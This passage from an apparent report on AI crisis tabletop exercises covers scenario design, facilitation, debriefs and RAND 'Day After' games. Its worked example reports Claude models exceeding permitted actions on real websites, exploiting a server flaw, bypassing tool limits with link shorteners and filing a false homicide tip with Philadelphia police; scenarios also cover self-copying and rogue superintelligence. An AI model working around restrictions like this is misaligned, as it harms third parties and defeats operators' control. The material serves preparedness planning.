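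The technology was the same in both versions, so the difference came from participants' beliefs about the two governments, and perhaps from who was in each group. Those beliefs may be reasonable, but a workshop that had used only one version would have reported a very different view of concentrated power.

In the Rogue ASI discussion, participants disagreed about whether preparation could help. Many thought even extensive plans might fail because people cannot imagine what a superintelligence would do. Others proposed isolated networks, stockpiles and non-digital backups, and some wanted to try negotiating with the superintelligence. Participants also considered destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses, but acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation. They put the most weight on preventing such a system through international agreements.

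A larger disagreement across the groups was about how widely to spread control of AI. In the closing session, one participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands, which suggests spreading control more widely. But the AI Stall and Precarious Precipice groups had worried about what criminals and small groups could do with widely available AI. A government can't fully address both concerns. It might restrict the most dangerous systems while preventing any one company or leader from controlling them, but the workshop did not work out how.

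### From discussion to recommendations

Participants in the closing session proposed a government AI mission office, early warning of new capabilities, protected channels for reporting incidents, and critical infrastructure status for some AI labs so that they could share security information. One asked which objective measures should trigger a response. That question would have been a good starting point for a crisis exercise, because someone would have had to set a threshold and say who would act when a model passed it.

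Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their policy list into two groups. "No regrets" actions, such as better incident monitoring, are useful in most futures. "Necessary bets", such as an international agreement able to enforce a moratorium on superintelligence, matter mainly in one. Normally a government would carry out the first group and only prepare the second, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that AI may move too fast for that, so governments may need to start both now. The two also recommend that no one develop human-level AI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable.

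The organisers' main conclusion is that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. That may be right, but the workshop is weak evidence for it. The organisers chose the extreme scenarios because they already thought governments neglected them, and participants had read the background paper beforehand. Participants could comment on a draft, but the published text does not necessarily represent all their views. The discussions are better evidence of what officials and experts notice once they accept the scenarios as a premise.

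### Likelihood, severity, spread and weakness

Organisers can choose a scenario by at least four rules, each of which gives a different version of the copied-model scenario. The most likely version might be an ordinary theft by a criminal group. The most severe might be a highly capable model that made the copy itself and resists every attempt to shut it down. An organiser who wanted to cover the widest range would use several versions, including a deliberate theft and an accidental escape. One who wanted to test a known weakness might put the servers in a country with which the government has no legal assistance treaty.

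Choosing the most likely event is easy to defend to a minister, and it makes sense for cyberattacks that happen every week. But it requires an estimate of likelihood, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that experts' forecasts of AI progress differ enormously. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year, so an organiser who relied on it could miss new kinds of AI failure. Britain's preparations for pandemic influenza before COVID-19 are a familiar example of the danger of relying on one forecast.

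Choosing a scenario for its severity avoids some of this difficulty. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would be too much for governments to ignore. But severity alone sets no limit, because an organiser can always imagine something worse. A remote catastrophe can then displace a smaller crisis that officials could do something about.

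To get the widest range of scenarios, Mengesha and colleagues choose a few two-way distinctions in advance, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each combination. Three distinctions give eight scenarios. If several candidates fit a combination, they choose the most severe. Whoever picks the distinctions can still bias the set, but outsiders can see which distinctions were used.

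British officials have used both calculation and judgement to choose scenarios. For its first AI scenarios, the Government Office for Science took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible or self-contradictory ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 profiles. These were too many to examine, and the office kept many of the earlier themes when it rewrote the scenarios. It added one new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities.

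A scenario that tests a known weakness is probably the best choice for an institution with one day and an existing plan, because it is most likely to lead to a fix that someone can make. But it can't reveal weaknesses that nobody suspects. Organisers who run a series of exercises can use a wider range of scenarios.

### Twelve terrorist attacks out of fifteen

The best-documented example of a lopsided set of scenarios comes from American emergency planning after the attacks of September 2001. The president's Homeland Security Council developed 15 National Planning Scenarios. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 12 terrorist attacks among them, including attacks with a nuclear device, anthrax, plague and nerve agent, and a cyberattack. The other three scenarios were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

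According to the *National Planning Scenarios* (2006), the planners wanted the fewest credible scenarios that would cover the range of responses. They did not rank the scenarios by risk, and they considered consequences instead of probabilities because they had little basis for estimating the chance of a terrorist attack. They left out events for which they thought responders already had well-tested plans, and events that would require only part of the response to something already on the list. They therefore excluded industrial accidents and floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster. The document also acknowledges that neither intelligence agencies nor the police had credible, specific intelligence that anyone was planning attacks like those in the scenarios.

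State and local officials questioned whether the scenarios were plausible and how many were about terrorism. But having 12 terrorism scenarios did less damage than that number suggests. The Department of Homeland Security used the scenarios to list more than 1,600 tasks, reduced these to about 300 critical ones, and derived 36 capabilities that responders would need. GAO found that 30 of the 36, such as search and rescue, were useful in both terrorist attacks and natural or accidental disasters.

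The emphasis on terrorism did more harm in federal grants. State and local responders told GAO that the grants focused too heavily on terrorism, and they tried to buy equipment they could also use in the emergencies they faced more often. The scenario list was not the main cause, since Congress and the president had also ordered a special emphasis on terrorism. But national exercises were also based on the scenarios, so the same priorities shaped what agencies rehearsed.

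Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, weeks after the auditors finished. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) reported that the department had agreed only that year, after responders complained, to shift its help from preventing terrorism to preparing for all hazards. A White House review after the storm called for the country to plan, equip and train for all types of emergency. A major hurricane had been among the 15 scenarios all along, so adding a neglected event to a list does not by itself prepare anyone for it.

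The Ottawa set has a similar skew. Three of its five scenarios, and five of its seven discussions, involved superintelligence. One way to correct for this is to look, as the auditors did, for proposals that recur in different circumstances. The Precarious Precipice group and the group on rival companies both wanted an incident-reporting system. Protected archives of knowledge came up in Precarious Precipice, the American version of Hyperpower and Rogue ASI. Such proposals would still be useful if the organisers had chosen the wrong future, whereas a new international body to govern superintelligence might not be.

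### Too mild or too extreme

If a scenario is too mild, officials follow the existing plan, it works, and they learn nothing. One company's chatbot going offline for an afternoon would probably have this effect. If the scenario is too extreme, participants may dismiss it, or accept it and conclude that nothing they do matters. Rogue ASI came close to the second outcome, since its premise was that once such a system could outthink humanity, it would most likely be too late to stop it.

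An extreme scenario can still lead to preparations that help in other emergencies. One participant in that discussion compared these preparations to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams. For example, isolated backup systems designed for a superintelligence scenario would also help in a large cyberattack.

Organisers sometimes include scenarios they don't believe in. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call both minimal AI progress (the AI Stall scenario) and reliable human control of superintelligence highly unrealistic, yet three of their five scenarios assume one or the other. They kept AI Stall to mark the lower end of the range, and controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. These reasons are sensible in a discussion of possible worlds but would be harder to defend in a crisis exercise, where an official who thinks the premise is impossible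 can blame the scenario for any failure.

The Government Office for Science wants scenarios to be plausible but "stretching", and accepts that readers will have to suspend some disbelief. Organisers can manage this by starting with something that has happened and changing one fact at a time. An exercise could begin with agents escaping a test environment, as they did in 2026, then have them copy a model to a foreign server, and then have somebody post it for download. If participants object at the second step, the organisers know which assumption to defend or drop.

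### How quickly scenarios go out of date

At an OECD forum in April 2023, speakers each discussed one of three imagined futures. In one, advances in language models had given everyone a capable personal assistant. By late 2025, about 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and officials needed to discuss assistants as a technology already in use, even if they could not yet do everything the scenario described.

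Slow publication makes the problem worse. The Government Office for Science based its *AI 2030 Scenarios* on work done in 2023. The text is dated January 2024, but the office didn't publish it until April 2025, and it had to issue a new set of scenarios in June 2026. Between March 2024 and February 2026, the length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time grew from around 4 minutes to 12 hours. The office took these figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and cautions that they don't show equal progress in other kinds of work.

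The Ottawa scenarios became outdated just as fast. Precarious Precipice is set in 2030, when AI agents can do coding and engineering tasks that take an expert several hours or days. By METR's measure, models had reached the lower end of that range in software by February 2026. The scenario also includes growing calls to keep the benefits of existing AI while preventing anything more dangerous, and by September 2026 the head of Anthropic was proposing a coordinated slowdown. Even AI Stall needed adjusting. In the grid of 30 combinations, a stall means that AI in 2030 resembles AI in 2025, but the scenario's description compares it with AI in 2026 because another year of progress had already happened.

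The assumption that has aged worst is probably that loss of control comes with superintelligence. The Ottawa set treats self-replication as something a rogue superintelligence would eventually master. If Anthropic's October 2026 warning about self-copying systems proves right, governments will face part of the Rogue ASI scenario with far weaker systems, which they may have a better chance of stopping.

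Organisers can make scenarios last longer by tying them to what AI can do instead of to a year. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that changing 2030 to 2027 or 2035 would alter the odds of each of their trajectories but not the logic. Mengesha and colleagues recommend revisiting a set of scenarios whenever events pass signposts agreed in advance. They cite the National Planning Scenarios, which kept shaping American preparedness long after the threats had changed. The document included a warning that the scenarios would need revision. For a crisis exercise, organisers can use a simpler check, in which someone who works with current models reads the script the week before and marks whatever is no longer true.

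## How an exercise is run and debriefed

Once organisers have a script that fits current AI, they run a tabletop exercise in which participants make decisions and then examine them. The exercise usually has nine steps, though a short one merges several.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | A plan, power or principle that somebody doubts | A few questions for the exercise to answer |
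| Roles | The guest list and the interests at stake | Groups, a facilitator and a note-taker |
| Briefing | Background facts and the rules of the session | A common starting point |
| First inject | A scripted event | A problem that needs a response |
| Deliberation | The inject and participants' knowledge of their own institutions | Options, objections and gaps |
| Decision | The options | A written choice, with a name and a time |
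| Adjudication | The decisions | Their consequences |
| Later turns | The consequences and a new inject | Decisions under greater strain |
| Debrief | Notes, decisions and memories | Findings, and people to act on them |

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour exercise. They worked through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, according to CISA's press release. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that OpenAI and Nvidia also took part.

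Participants in exercises like this work from a situation manual, a booklet that contains the scenario and the questions. A template from CISA (2025) opens with instructions on how widely readers may share the document, followed by general information, an overview and two modules. Each module is a block of the exercise with its own inject, discussion questions and desired outcome. The appendices include spare questions, case studies and a list of contacts.

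The Australian National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) is a facilitator's guide to three small, 60-minute exercises for businesses and other organisations. The scenarios involve a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may be discriminating against applicants, and an AI-assisted grant application with false citations. Each exercise is for three to five people, including a facilitator, who doesn't need to be senior or an expert.

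Five people in an hour-long session can each speak for 12 minutes, but 50 people in a single four-hour discussion would get less than five minutes each. Organisers of large exercises therefore have to divide participants into groups, or most of them will only listen.

### Objectives, roles and briefing

A good objective is a question that the session can answer. At an exercise in Dalian, China, in August 2026, the question was whether participants would know whom to call when an AI-related disruption crossed borders (Luo and Miailhe, 2026). "Raise awareness of AI risk" is a poor objective because almost any conversation about AI would meet it. For the copied-model scenario, an organiser might ask whether the cybersecurity agency can name the person who would persuade the cloud company to close the account. Each objective needs an inject and time for discussion, so half a day has room for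 two or three.

Organisers then decide whether participants will play themselves. In January 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, held a tabletop exercise with public safety leaders and federal officials at an emergency operations centre in Virginia (*CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response*, 2025). The scenarios covered problems AI could cause in the emergency services' work. At a Washington symposium that April, by contrast, participants played the CIA, the State Department and China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025).

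Officials who play themselves can reveal a real gap, such as a missing phone number. Playing someone else's role helps people see a crisis from another agency's position, and it lets organisers represent a government that would never send anyone. But someone who has never worked at the CIA can only guess what it would do, so their decisions are weak evidence about the agency.

Someone also has to take notes. In the Australian exercises, the facilitator does this while reading out the scenario, keeping time and asking questions. One person can manage all of this with a group of four but would struggle with 40.

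The briefing should give participants enough to start without revealing the plot. The National AI Centre wants participants to read its guidance on responsible AI use beforehand, but to see the scenario for the first time on the day. The facilitator keeps the injects hidden. The Center for AI Policy began with presentations on how AI capabilities had improved and might improve further. This helps people who don't follow the field, but participants who have just heard forecasts of danger may repeat them as their own conclusions.

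Participants can also use a briefing to agree on terms. Clayton Romans of CISA told CyberScoop that part of the work was establishing a common vocabulary with companies new to the field. He explained that an incident might endanger an AI system itself or another system that an AI had created. CISA also used the exercise to develop a playbook for such incidents.

### Who sits with whom

In a mixed group, the seating plan determines which arguments people have. *Stress-Testing AI Threats to Elections*, by Mathews, Sawyer and colleagues, describes an election exercise that the University of British Columbia ran twice at a conference in Vancouver in September 2025. The exercise was set in Cascadia, an imaginary country holding its first national election in which the election authority could order websites to remove disinformation and incitement to violence.

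The organisers seated people by sector: government, civil society, academia, technology companies, and "nefarious influencers". They gave each group a list of actors who disagreed with one another. The civil society list included civil liberties advocates, journalists, and groups representing religious and ethnic minorities. The technology companies differed on free speech, and one of the influencers was a teenager willing to spread disinformation for money.

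The exercise had four phases. Participants first discussed their sector's role and the threats from AI. In the second phase, deepfakes of candidates appeared online, some of them sexualised, though few people had seen them. In the third, set late in the campaign, an anti-government streamer urged followers to use AI to make content claiming that the ballot-counting machines were defective. In the final phase, participants discussed lessons.

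Each sector was divided, so it had to settle an internal argument before it could deal with the others. One civil society group struggled over whether to demand action on deepfakes that might not be illegal. A group of academics debated whether exposing harmful content would spread it further. Participants said they better appreciated that sectors are not monolithic. The organisers had written those divisions into the roles, so this is better evidence that the seating plan worked than that real sectors are divided. The groups were also probably very small. The organisers surveyed 14 people in one session and 13 in the other, and if that was everyone, each sector had fewer than three people to represent a list of actors.

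Seating by sector suits questions about who does what within one country. For a crisis that crosses borders, organisers can seat people by region. Chatham House and AI Safety Asia did this in Geneva in July 2026 for a scenario about a disruption to shipping. The following month, AI Safety Asia facilitated the Dalian exercise, also about shipping and trade, alongside a meeting of officials from APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. About 40 people from a dozen economies worked in two taskforces over three rounds. The scenario didn't mention any AI provider or current regional issue, so nobody had to defend a company or policy from home.

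The two Dalian taskforces worked separately, but both asked for a cooperation channel agreed in advance and running from technical staff up to trade officials, a clear allocation of responsibility with a human in the loop, and cooperation on standards. No single forceful participant could have caused that agreement, which is a good reason to run groups in parallel. But both taskforces used the same scenario, so any gap in it would have affected both.

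### From the inject to a decision

An inject should force a choice. If the facilitator only announces that deepfakes are circulating, participants can say that this is worrying and carry on. Participants in Vancouver also had to debate whether the election authority should order the deepfakes' removal. This was harder to decide because the deepfakes had few views, and an order might draw more attention to them.

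An inject should also leave out what participants would not know in a real crisis. The Washington symposium exercise began with ambiguous intelligence that a frontier AI lab might have lost control of a system, and participants had to respond before they knew whether it had.

To measure the effect of this uncertainty, the Dalian organisers had each participant record in every round their level of concern, their estimate of the economic impact, and how well they understood the cause. Concern and estimated impact rose sharply from the second round, but understanding stayed low until late in the exercise. Luo and Miailhe conclude that emergency arrangements will start too late if they require a confirmed cause. This is plausible and matters for how governments set escalation thresholds. But the organisers controlled when the cause became clear, so although the exercise is evidence of how people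 react without a diagnosis, it can't be used to estimate how long a diagnosis would take in reality.

Having people write down their individual ratings before the discussion also prevents the most senior person in the room from influencing those ratings.

During deliberation, the facilitator's most useful tool is the follow-up question. The National AI Centre tells facilitators to respond to "We would check the policy" by asking which policy, who owns it and where the organisation has recorded it. In the copied-model scenario, if an official says she would contact the cloud company, the facilitator would ask her to name the person she would call, and then ask what she would do if that person refused to help. If she can't give a specific answer, the note-taker records the gap.

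The Australian guide also tells facilitators to steer participants away from how the AI works and back to who is accountable. This suits a scenario about a chatbot that misleads customers, because the company can switch the chatbot off, and the harder questions are who should have noticed and who will compensate the customers. But in some scenarios, technical facts determine what participants can do. If a model has copied itself, they need to know whether closing one account would destroy the only copy. These scenarios need a technical expert in the room, though it doesn't have to be the facilitator.

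Deliberation ends when the group writes down what it will do, who will do it and by when. Without a written decision, participants can settle for "monitoring the situation" and will remember the discussion differently in the debrief.

### Adjudication and later turns

The Australian exercises have almost no adjudication. Facilitators use the injects as written, whatever the team has decided. This makes the exercises cheap to run and lets an organisation compare several teams. But a team that responds well faces the same next event as a team that does nothing, so neither learns whether its decision would have helped. The ballot-machine campaign in Vancouver also seems to have gone ahead regardless of what the groups had done about the deepfakes.

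Organisers who want decisions to have consequences can write branches in advance or have an expert rule on the spot. In a written branch, for example, the cloud company closes the account within an hour if the group calls it in the first turn; otherwise, the model copies itself to a second provider. An expert can deal with decisions that nobody foresaw, but the group may learn something false if the expert is wrong. With either method, the facilitator should explain the reason for each outcome so that participants can dispute it in the debrief.

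Organisers usually make the problem harder in later turns. The Vancouver participants rated the ballot-machine campaign a bigger threat than the deepfakes, particularly because it came on the eve of voting. In RAND's European exercises, the second turn introduced an open-weight rival to the original model, which removed the leverage that governments had in the first turn.

A later turn is most informative when it changes only one condition, because the group can then see why a response that worked before no longer does. The symposium exercise changed several, adding foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had achieved artificial general intelligence. One attendee, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and that writing one to cover them all seemed impossible. His reaction to so many simultaneous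 problems is understandable, but it does little to help an agency decide which plan to write first.

### The debrief

A debrief should start with the note-taker going through the log, including when each inject arrived, what the group decided and how long it took. The group then discusses why it made those decisions, and only afterwards what should change. If participants skip to solutions, they tend to propose whatever they favoured before the exercise.

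People also have to feel able to admit mistakes, because an official who expects blame is unlikely to say that she didn't know who was on duty. AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, a guide from the US government's health research agency, advises team leaders to reinforce what went well and avoid blaming individuals for what did not. Australian facilitators start by explaining that the session is meant to find gaps in systems and processes.

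Even a debrief that avoids blame has to make named people responsible for follow-up. The National AI Centre asks teams to identify up to three priority issues and one to three actions they could realistically progress in the next few months. Someone is made accountable for each, and a short summary is circulated after the session. The centre suggests 10 minutes for all this. Because the debrief comes last, it gets cut short when earlier steps overrun.

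Some organisers also survey participants before and after the exercise. In Vancouver, participants rated three statements on a five-point scale. Their average rating of the AI threat to elections rose from 3.9 to 4.0. Mathews and colleagues appear to have swapped the combined averages for the other two statements. They report that support for the election authority's power to order removals rose from 4.3 to 4.4, although neither session's average was above 4.1. The separate session averages imply that this support rose from about 3.6 to 3.8, which are the figures they report for the importance of academic researchers.

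Either way, the changes are too small to mean much with 27 people. A participant might also learn a lot about responding to a deepfake without changing her view of how dangerous deepfakes are.

### Evidence from research on debriefs

The evidence on debriefs is much better than the evidence on most other parts of an exercise. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis to examine whether debriefs improve performance. They counted a discussion as a debrief only if participants worked things out for themselves instead of just receiving feedback, and if its purpose was learning, not appraisal. The discussion also had to concern specific events and draw on more than one source of information, such as several team members or a video.

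Across 46 samples totaling 2,136 individuals or teams, debriefs improved performance by an average of *d* = 0.67, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, that gain moves an average performer from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the effect as a 25% improvement, which matches the gain in percentile points and does not mean that scores rose by a quarter. Without three unusually large results, the effect falls to 0.54, which would move the same performer to about the 71st percentile.

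Debriefs with a facilitator had an average effect of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for those without one, but only two samples lacked a facilitator. Highly structured debriefs did better than moderately structured ones (0.69 against 0.54), and the effect was 0.32 in the only study of an unstructured debrief. Video and other multimedia aids made no meaningful difference. These results give organisers some reason to appoint a facilitator and prepare the questions, but little reason to pay for recording equipment.

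The length of the debrief was not significantly related to its effect either. But the average debrief lasted only about 18 minutes and the average team had about five members, so organisers can infer little about how long two dozen people from different institutions would need.

Most of the samples came from medical settings, and 40 of the 46 involved simulated tasks. In a typical design, a team might treat a simulated patient, discuss what happened and then treat another, and researchers compare the two performances. By contrast, a policy exercise rarely has an agreed way to score decisions, and the group usually doesn't get a second attempt.

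The studies reported an average of more than three debriefs each, whereas a government exercise may have only one. Participants in a policy exercise may also be strangers who return to different employers the next day. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli say earlier research had not adequately covered the difference between temporary and established teams. They also caution that many of the studies did not assign people at random, so better teams might have been more likely to get a debrief. However, they found similar effects when they compared teams with their own earlier performance.

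The meta-analysis therefore supports the claim that a group that holds a good debrief after a policy exercise will probably do better if it faces a similar problem again. It doesn't show whether a ministry will then change its emergency plan, because none of its outcomes was a change of that kind. Organisers can come closer to the conditions of the research by giving participants a second attempt at the same problem.

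### The false tip in Philadelphia

Recent incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models provide good material for a worked example. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) disclosed that the models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In some cases, a model exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, or used link shorteners to get around limits on its tools. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

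One of them was a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved homicides. It was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and said it had seen someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page didn't describe a suspect, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out.

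The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and stopped the automated testing process that had produced it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reported that Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The false tip looks different, because Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Nobody had foreseen that an ordinary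 form might go to a homicide unit.

This makes it a good test of the principle "humans stay in control", because the principle doesn't settle whether humans were in control here. The developer could argue that they were, because humans had designed the test, written its instructions and stopped it when they found the problem. The police could answer that no human had decided to send them a tip.

### An illustrative half-day for 24 people

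The following exercise is a hypothetical example. It starts with the statement "humans stay in control" and ends with a duty that has an owner, a trigger and a deadline.

The organisers seat 24 people at four tables of six, and give the company and the city invented names. As in Vancouver, each table includes people with different interests:

- The developer's table has an engineer who wants to report any problem immediately and a lawyer who wants to finish the internal review first.
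- The city's table includes a detective, the manager of the police website and the mayor's press officer.
- At the national table are officials from a cybersecurity agency, a justice ministry and a government AI institute, each with a claim to lead.
- The public's table has a relative of the murder victim, a civil liberties lawyer and a reporter.

People play their own jobs where possible. A facilitator, a note-taker and an AI expert who adjudicates are additional to the 24.

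| Time | Activity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Objective, ground rules and a short briefing on AI agents | A common starting point |
| 9:20 | Each table writes what "humans stay in control" requires | Four interpretations |
| 9:40 | First inject: the developer finds the false tip | A written decision from each table |
| 10:15 | Adjudication and reports from the tables | Consequences of the first decisions |
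| 10:35 | Break | Time for the facilitator to prepare the next turn |
| 10:50 | Second inject: another tip has reached detectives | A second set of decisions |
| 11:25 | Adjudication | Consequences of the second decisions |
| 11:40 | Debrief | Up to three gaps |
| 12:20 | Redrafting, then a second attempt at the first inject | A specific duty |
| 12:50 | Follow-up | Names and dates |
| 13:00 | End | |

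The objective is to find out who would tell the police about an AI system's false tip, and how soon. At 9:20, before they know the scenario, the participants at each table write down how they interpret the principle. The developer's group might write that a person must be able to stop the system, while the city's group might write that a person must approve anything the system sends to the authorities. The organisers keep these answers for later.

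In the first inject, an engineer at the developer discovers that a model sent a false tip ten weeks earlier. Only the developer's table is told this. The city's table gets a list of tips from that period, including those in the spam folder, and has to say how it would notice that a machine had written one. The national table decides which agency should take a call from an AI developer. The public's table decides what the victim's family should hear and from whom. This gives everyone something to do without telling them anything they wouldn't know.

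The adjudicator applies two rules written in advance. If the developer's table decides to complete its review before telling anyone, the police hear nine days later, as they did in Philadelphia. If the developer calls at once but the city's table has not said who would answer, the message sits in a general inbox until the next turn. The first rule makes the developer's delay visible, and the second tests whether the city could have used an early warning.

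The second inject changes one important fact. The spam filter missed a false tip that the same test sent to police in a neighbouring country, and detectives there have questioned a man who lives on the street the tip mentions. A reporter plans to publish the story at six o'clock. The developer doesn't yet know how many other forms the model has submitted.

Participants now have to decide who will call the foreign police and whether the developer should stop all testing on live websites or only the process that sent the tips. Officials at the national table must also decide whether this is still a matter for one police force or has become a national incident. If they disagree, the note-taker records the condition each would use to make that decision, because they will need an escalation threshold later.

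Suppose the log shows that the developer's engineer wanted to call the police at once, the lawyer assumed that the national government would do it, and the participants at the national table expected the developer to. In the debrief, the facilitator asks why they made these assumptions. It is then clear that nobody had the job of calling the police, and that gap can be fixed.

At 12:20 the group returns to its original principle and rewrites it. One possible version is:

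> The developer's head of evaluations must ensure that a person checks every form a model submits to a live public website within seven days of submission. If anyone finds a false or unauthorised submission, the head of evaluations must tell the organisation that runs the website within 24 hours.

The owner is the head of evaluations, the trigger is the discovery of a false or unauthorised submission, and the deadline is 24 hours. The seven-day check is needed because a deadline that starts at discovery would have made little difference in Philadelphia. Anthropic would have told the police by 29 September instead of 7 October, cutting the total delay from 81 days to 73. With the check as well, somebody would have found the tip by 25 July and told the police by 26 July, eight days after the model sent it, assuming the checker recognised the tip as false.

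The wording of the trigger matters too. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, on the day of Anthropic's disclosure, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. As described, that requirement has an owner and a trigger but no deadline. Whether the false tip was a security incident is also debatable, since there was no sign of unauthorised access to police systems. The group can avoid this argument by defining the trigger by what the model did.

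Some participants will want a stricter rule, in which a person approves every form before a model submits it. This is closer to the original idea of human control and could have prevented the tip. Participants at the developer's table may object that it would make automated testing on large numbers of web pages impractical. Anthropic went further and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If the group can't agree, it should record both versions and who supports each.

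The participants then replay the first inject under the new wording. The developer's table should now know immediately who has to call the city. If the city's table still has nobody to answer, the group adds a second duty requiring the manager of the police website to provide a contact who can receive such reports at any hour.

In the last ten minutes, the participants agree on who will do what. If one of them is a head of evaluations in real life, she could introduce the seven-day check at her own company within weeks. Making it a duty for every developer would require a ministry to take it up, so the group names an official to raise it there and sets a date for her to report back.

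## What officials did in simulated AI crises

RAND has published results from dozens of AI crisis exercises, most of which use a method it calls "The Day After". These sessions are shorter than the half-day session in Philadelphia, and participants play top government officials.

### The Day After method

The method dates from the early 1990s. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) used it to explore how the spread of nuclear weapons would affect American strategy after the Cold War. RAND then applied it to computer attacks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise about a fictional conflict with Iran, which RAND ran six times in the first half of 1995 with senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry. Repeating the exercise let researchers see which opinions recurred, as the parallel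 taskforces in Dalian did.

The current series, Infinite Potential, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at every intellectual task, though experts dispute the definition. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 16 people meet for two hours as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent the interests of their assigned post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

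In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The players question the expert, discuss courses of action prepared by their fictional staff, and recommend one to the president. The second turn is often set about a week later, when the crisis has usually become worse, and the players make a new recommendation. The facilitator then asks them to reconsider their first recommendation. In some sessions the players also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to identify what the government could have done earlier to prevent it or limit the damage.

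In the copied-model example, the committee might begin by asking the cloud company to close the account. In the second turn, it learns of another copy, hosted by a provider that refuses to cooperate. When the players backcast, they might conclude that the government should have had an agreement with the main cloud companies before the crisis.

A session produces a list of things to prepare. Note-takers record the questions that players' decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the response plans ("playbooks") they wished someone had written. Note-takers also add needs that the discussion only implied, so part of each list is their own interpretation.

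Smith and colleagues chose this method because they doubt that the US government can deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance. They think AGI's effects are too uncertain for that, and expect policy to develop through crises. They kept the sessions short and required no preparation so that RAND could repeat them with many groups. By late 2025, the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven of RAND. That works out at 13 or 14 people per session. The number of simulations is now in the hundreds, according to the centre's web page, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

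### FlowGPT in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND's European branch ran three Day After exercises, one each for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. It ran them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. The organisers based the exercises on the 2026 edition of the international scientific report initiated at the Bletchley summit.

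In the simulated crisis, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer. RAND reports that this made the officials' choice much harder, because acting against the company, a national asset, meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting political and economic damage.

The officials also had no trustworthy way to evaluate FlowGPT themselves, so they had to rely on risk assessments that the developer provided voluntarily and might have slanted. A government in this position must decide whether to restrict a company's product using evidence that the company mostly controls. The government's ministers also have a reason to believe a reassuring assessment, since they paid for the model.

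Because they had no escalation threshold, the officials also spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis when they could have been responding to it.

In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model as capable as FlowGPT, with few safety constraints. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can close a criminal's account, tighten the safeguards or give investigators its records, but it can't do any of this once the criminal has downloaded the model. Restricting FlowGPT would still hurt the national champion, but the criminals could now switch to the competitor's model.

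The remaining option was defence, and the officials' proposals for protecting vulnerable infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on critical systems. Restricting access loses most of its value in the second turn of the exercise, but a simulated attack can reveal a hospital's weak point whichever model the criminals use.

The officials also had to decide whether to share threat intelligence only with a small group of trusted allies or more broadly, even with potential adversaries. A small group is less likely to leak, but criminals using a downloadable model can attack any country, including those outside the group. RAND lists this among the issues that dominated all three sessions. It says there were six such issues but lists seven: the crisis threshold, the national champion, the lack of reliable evaluations, open-weight misuse, infrastructure,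 cooperation with allies, and using the crisis to win support for lasting reforms.

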